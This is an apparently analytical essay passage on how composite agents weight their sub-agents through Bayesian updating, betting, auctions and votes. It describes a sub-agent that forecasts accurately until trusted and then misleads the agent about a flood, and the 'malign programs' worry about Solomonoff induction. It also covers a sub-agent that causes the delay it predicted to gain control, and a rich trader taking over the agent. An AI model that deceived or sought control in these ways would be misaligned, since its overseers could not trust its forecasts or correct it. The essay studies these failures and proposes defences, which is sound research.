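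A source can also manufacture a track record by using copies that make different forecasts. With 1,024 copies, it can cover every possible sequence of ten wet and dry days, with each copy forecasting its own sequence with certainty. After ten days, one copy will have been right every time. An agent that follows the best record would trust that copy completely, although it has shown no skill. Bayes' rule corrects for this if the copies split one starting weight. The successful copy then starts with 1/1,024 of that weight, and ends with the same weight as a single sub-agent that started with all of it and always forecast 0.5.

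### Good forecasts until trusted

The honest rules are designed for sub-agents that want weight for its own sake. A sub-agent might instead want the composite agent to make a particular mistake, and forecast accurately until it can cause that mistake.

Suppose an honest sub-agent starts with a weight of 0.001. The others copy its forecasts for years, so the weights don't change. Then the honest sub-agent gives a flood a probability of 0.9, while the others give it 0.0001. The pooled probability is about 0.001, so nobody evacuates before the flood comes.

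By log loss, this is a success. The Bayesian guarantee limits the composite agent's total excess loss relative to the honest sub-agent to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, and its excess loss from the flood is 6.8. The honest sub-agent's weight jumps to 0.9, so the others can't do this again. But the guarantee only limits total loss, regardless of what depends on each forecast. The agent could have lost the same 6.9 nats by forecasting a 0.6 chance of rain instead of 0.8 for 75 days when only a few picnics depended on the forecasts.

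Measuring each loss by the damage the mistake causes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the flood is 1,000 times as bad as any ordinary mistake. Hedge's bound applies only to losses between 0 and 1, so the flood has to count as 1 and an ordinary mistake as 0.001. The limit of 34 for ten sub-agents over 1,000 rounds then allows as much damage as 34 floods.

Rules that track change also let a sub-agent regain weight after a betrayal. Suppose an agent has one honest sub-agent and one traitor, whose betrayal cuts its weight to 0.005, the floor that fixed share sets at a 1% rate. If the traitor then goes back to copying the honest sub-agent's forecasts, sharing alone raises its weight to 0.25 in about 68 days. Under Bayes' rule, its weight would stay where the betrayal left it. The agent therefore has to balance the benefit of restoring weight quickly to sub-agents that improve against the risk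 of doing the same for those that only appear to.

This problem comes up in a debate about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian averaging whose sub-agents are all possible computer programs that make predictions. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight. The worry is that some short programs might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that someone is using their output for forecasts, predict accurately for a long time, and then mislead that person when it matters most.

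Much of the disagreement is over which program is shorter. The honest program must describe the laws of our universe and locate the observer's data within it. The other program must describe the beings' universe and where to read their output, and the beings supply the forecasts. People who take the worry seriously argue that the beings could choose an output that is easy to describe and concentrate on the most important forecasts. Critics reply that the beings would also have to guess which of countless possible observers they were addressing, and that spreading their efforts over many would lose them as much weight as they had gained. If the honest program is ten bits longer, it starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, much as in the flood example.

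No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so its relevance to real composite agents is indirect. But the flood example requires only a few sub-agents that agree on ordinary days and share a reason to mislead on the same important day. If each misled on a different day, the others would outvote it.

One possible defence is to stop relying on weights when the stakes are high, and to act cautiously if any sub-agent with a good record gives a warning. That would have worked for the flood. But with thousands of sub-agents, some will nearly always be warning of something, and a traitor could keep the agent from acting at all by raising false alarms.

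### Should predictive success buy control?

Sub-agents have less reason to seek weight if it affects only the forecast. If weight also determines what the composite agent does, sub-agents that forecast well gain control over its actions.

One argument for giving them control starts from a problem with majorities. Suppose three sub-agents have £100 each and can bet on rain at even odds. They give rain probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A group can put all its money on whichever outcome its average forecast favours, or it can split the money between rain and no rain in proportion to that forecast. The table shows the three sub-agents' combined net bet.

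| Who pools their money | All on the likelier outcome | In proportion to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £100 on dry | £40 on rain |
| The first and second | £100 on rain | £40 on rain |
| All three | £300 on rain | £40 on rain |

With the all-or-nothing policy, the result depends on the boundaries between groups, so sub-agents have a reason to fight over them. The boundaries don't matter with proportional bets, which are Kelly bets at these odds. Under this policy, sub-agents with a minority view also bet their own share of the money instead of lending it to the majority. As bets pay off, each sub-agent's share changes according to Bayes' rule.

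If the average forecast of 0.567 is right, proportional betting lowers the group's expected profit from £40 on the £300 bet to about £5 on the £40 bet. The group gives up the difference so that no possible future leaves any view with nothing. The argument for doing this applies most naturally to money, which divides easily. A decision about whether to evacuate a town can't be divided in proportion to the weights.

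A theorem by Critch gives a different argument, which covers actions and values as well as money. It concerns an agent that serves several principals with different beliefs and preferences. If no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, each judging by their own beliefs, then the agent acts as though it maximised a weighted average of their preferences and updated the weights by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose A and B share a field and will plant it after seeing today's weather. A wants wheat and thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, while B wants barley and thinks the probability of a dry day is 0.6. Tossing a coin would give each a 0.5 chance of getting its crop, so both prefer to plant wheat after rain and barley after a dry day. With equal starting weights, Bayes' rule leads to the same plan, because rain raises A's weight to 0.667 and a dry day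 raises B's to 0.75.

Demski argues in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* that betting influence is optimal for the group but need not serve each member, so the theorem doesn't show that sub-agents would bet willingly. Kelly betting makes sense for someone who values the logarithm of what they stake, whereas influence usually matters only at tipping points. Suppose A has a weight of 0.6 and the sub-agent with the higher weight chooses the crop. A is sure to get wheat without betting. If it bets, a dry day would lower its weight to 0.333 and it would lose control of the crop, while rain would gain it nothing, so a selfish A would refuse. Demski sees members who do bet this way as altruistic, because they accept the bets for the sake of the policy as a whole.

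The agreement is also hard to enforce, because the loser of the bet would be better off breaking it once the weather is known. The theorem takes the starting weights as given, so it shows only that the principals would have agreed to bet on their disagreements, not that a good forecaster deserves more control than a poor one.

Giving a sub-agent control also changes what its forecasting record means. Strictly proper losses reward honesty on the assumption that a sub-agent can't affect the outcome. Suppose a sub-agent forecasts that a project will miss its deadline and has enough weight to set the schedule. It can gain weight, and with it more control, by causing the delay it predicted, even though the delay harms the project.

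### Markets, auctions and votes

One proposal for agents made of sub-agents uses a separate mechanism for each task instead of a single weight for each sub-agent. A prediction market combines forecasts, an auction chooses actions, and voting determines what to value.

Actions should be treated differently because a plan needs coordination. A trader who expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any part of it, but a sub-agent that wants the plan to happen needs control of every part at once. Averaging two incompatible plans may produce something worse than either. In an auction, the highest bidder carries out its plan, pays its bid and receives the reward that follows. A sensible sub-agent never bids more than the reward it expects, so it has no reason to exaggerate how good its plan is.

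Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer develop a theory along these lines in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their sub-agents are hypotheses that recommend a choice and promise a reward for it. The theory requires the composite agent not to overestimate its rewards in the long run, and to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. The agent may reject such a hypothesis only if the tests show that it doesn't deliver the promised reward.

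In one of their examples, the agent repeatedly chooses between a known payment x, between 0 and 1, and a payment equal to a distant binary digit of π. It can't calculate the digit in time, and half of these digits seem to be ones. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.9. In an auction it would pay 0.9 each time it won and receive 0.5 on average, so starting with 10, it would run out of money after about 25 wins. A hypothesis that recommends the known payment and promises exactly x always keeps its promise, which stops the agent from settling for less than x.

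An auction lets a specialist bid only on decisions it understands, so it doesn't need a good record on everything else. It also makes sub-agents spend money to gain control. Demski contrasts money with influence in a coalition, which members don't spend to get things done. So in Critch's theorem, a sub-agent can use its weight repeatedly without using it up.

Values need a third mechanism because no outcome shows that a preference was right. The proposal favours a random ballot, in which each sub-agent's first choice wins with probability equal to its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. If A and B have equal shares, each can vote for its own crop and get it half the time, or both can vote for "wheat after rain, barley after a dry day". Both prefer the second option, which gives them the benefit of the bet from Critch's theorem for this field only and leaves their shares equal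 for the next question. However, a sub-agent may pretend to want something extreme so that the others will offer more to win it over.

The mechanisms can still affect one another if money earned from forecasting also buys votes or actions. A rich enough trader could spend its money to make the world easy to predict, for example by having the agent sit in a dark room where nothing happens. If every sub-agent then correctly forecasts events with certainty, no wealth changes hands, and a trader with 90% of the wealth keeps it. The rich trader could also set goals it knows it can achieve and collect the rewards indefinitely.

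The proposal includes some safeguards. If rewards are easy to get, other sub-agents will bid more for the right to earn them, so the rich trader profits only from goals that it alone can achieve. Most sub-agents would vote against sitting in a dark room. Votes could also become more expensive as a trader buys more of them. If the total cost rises with the square of the number bought, 100 times as much money buys only 10 times as many votes.

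These safeguards work best before one trader has most of the wealth. After that, its rivals may be too poor to outbid or outvote it. The agent could regularly give small amounts of money to poor traders, much as fixed share returns weight to forecasters that have lost it, or sometimes try actions that the richest trader opposes. Both measures would slow a takeover, but they would also give some bad ideas more influence, and the agent would have to adopt them before any trader was rich enough to block them.
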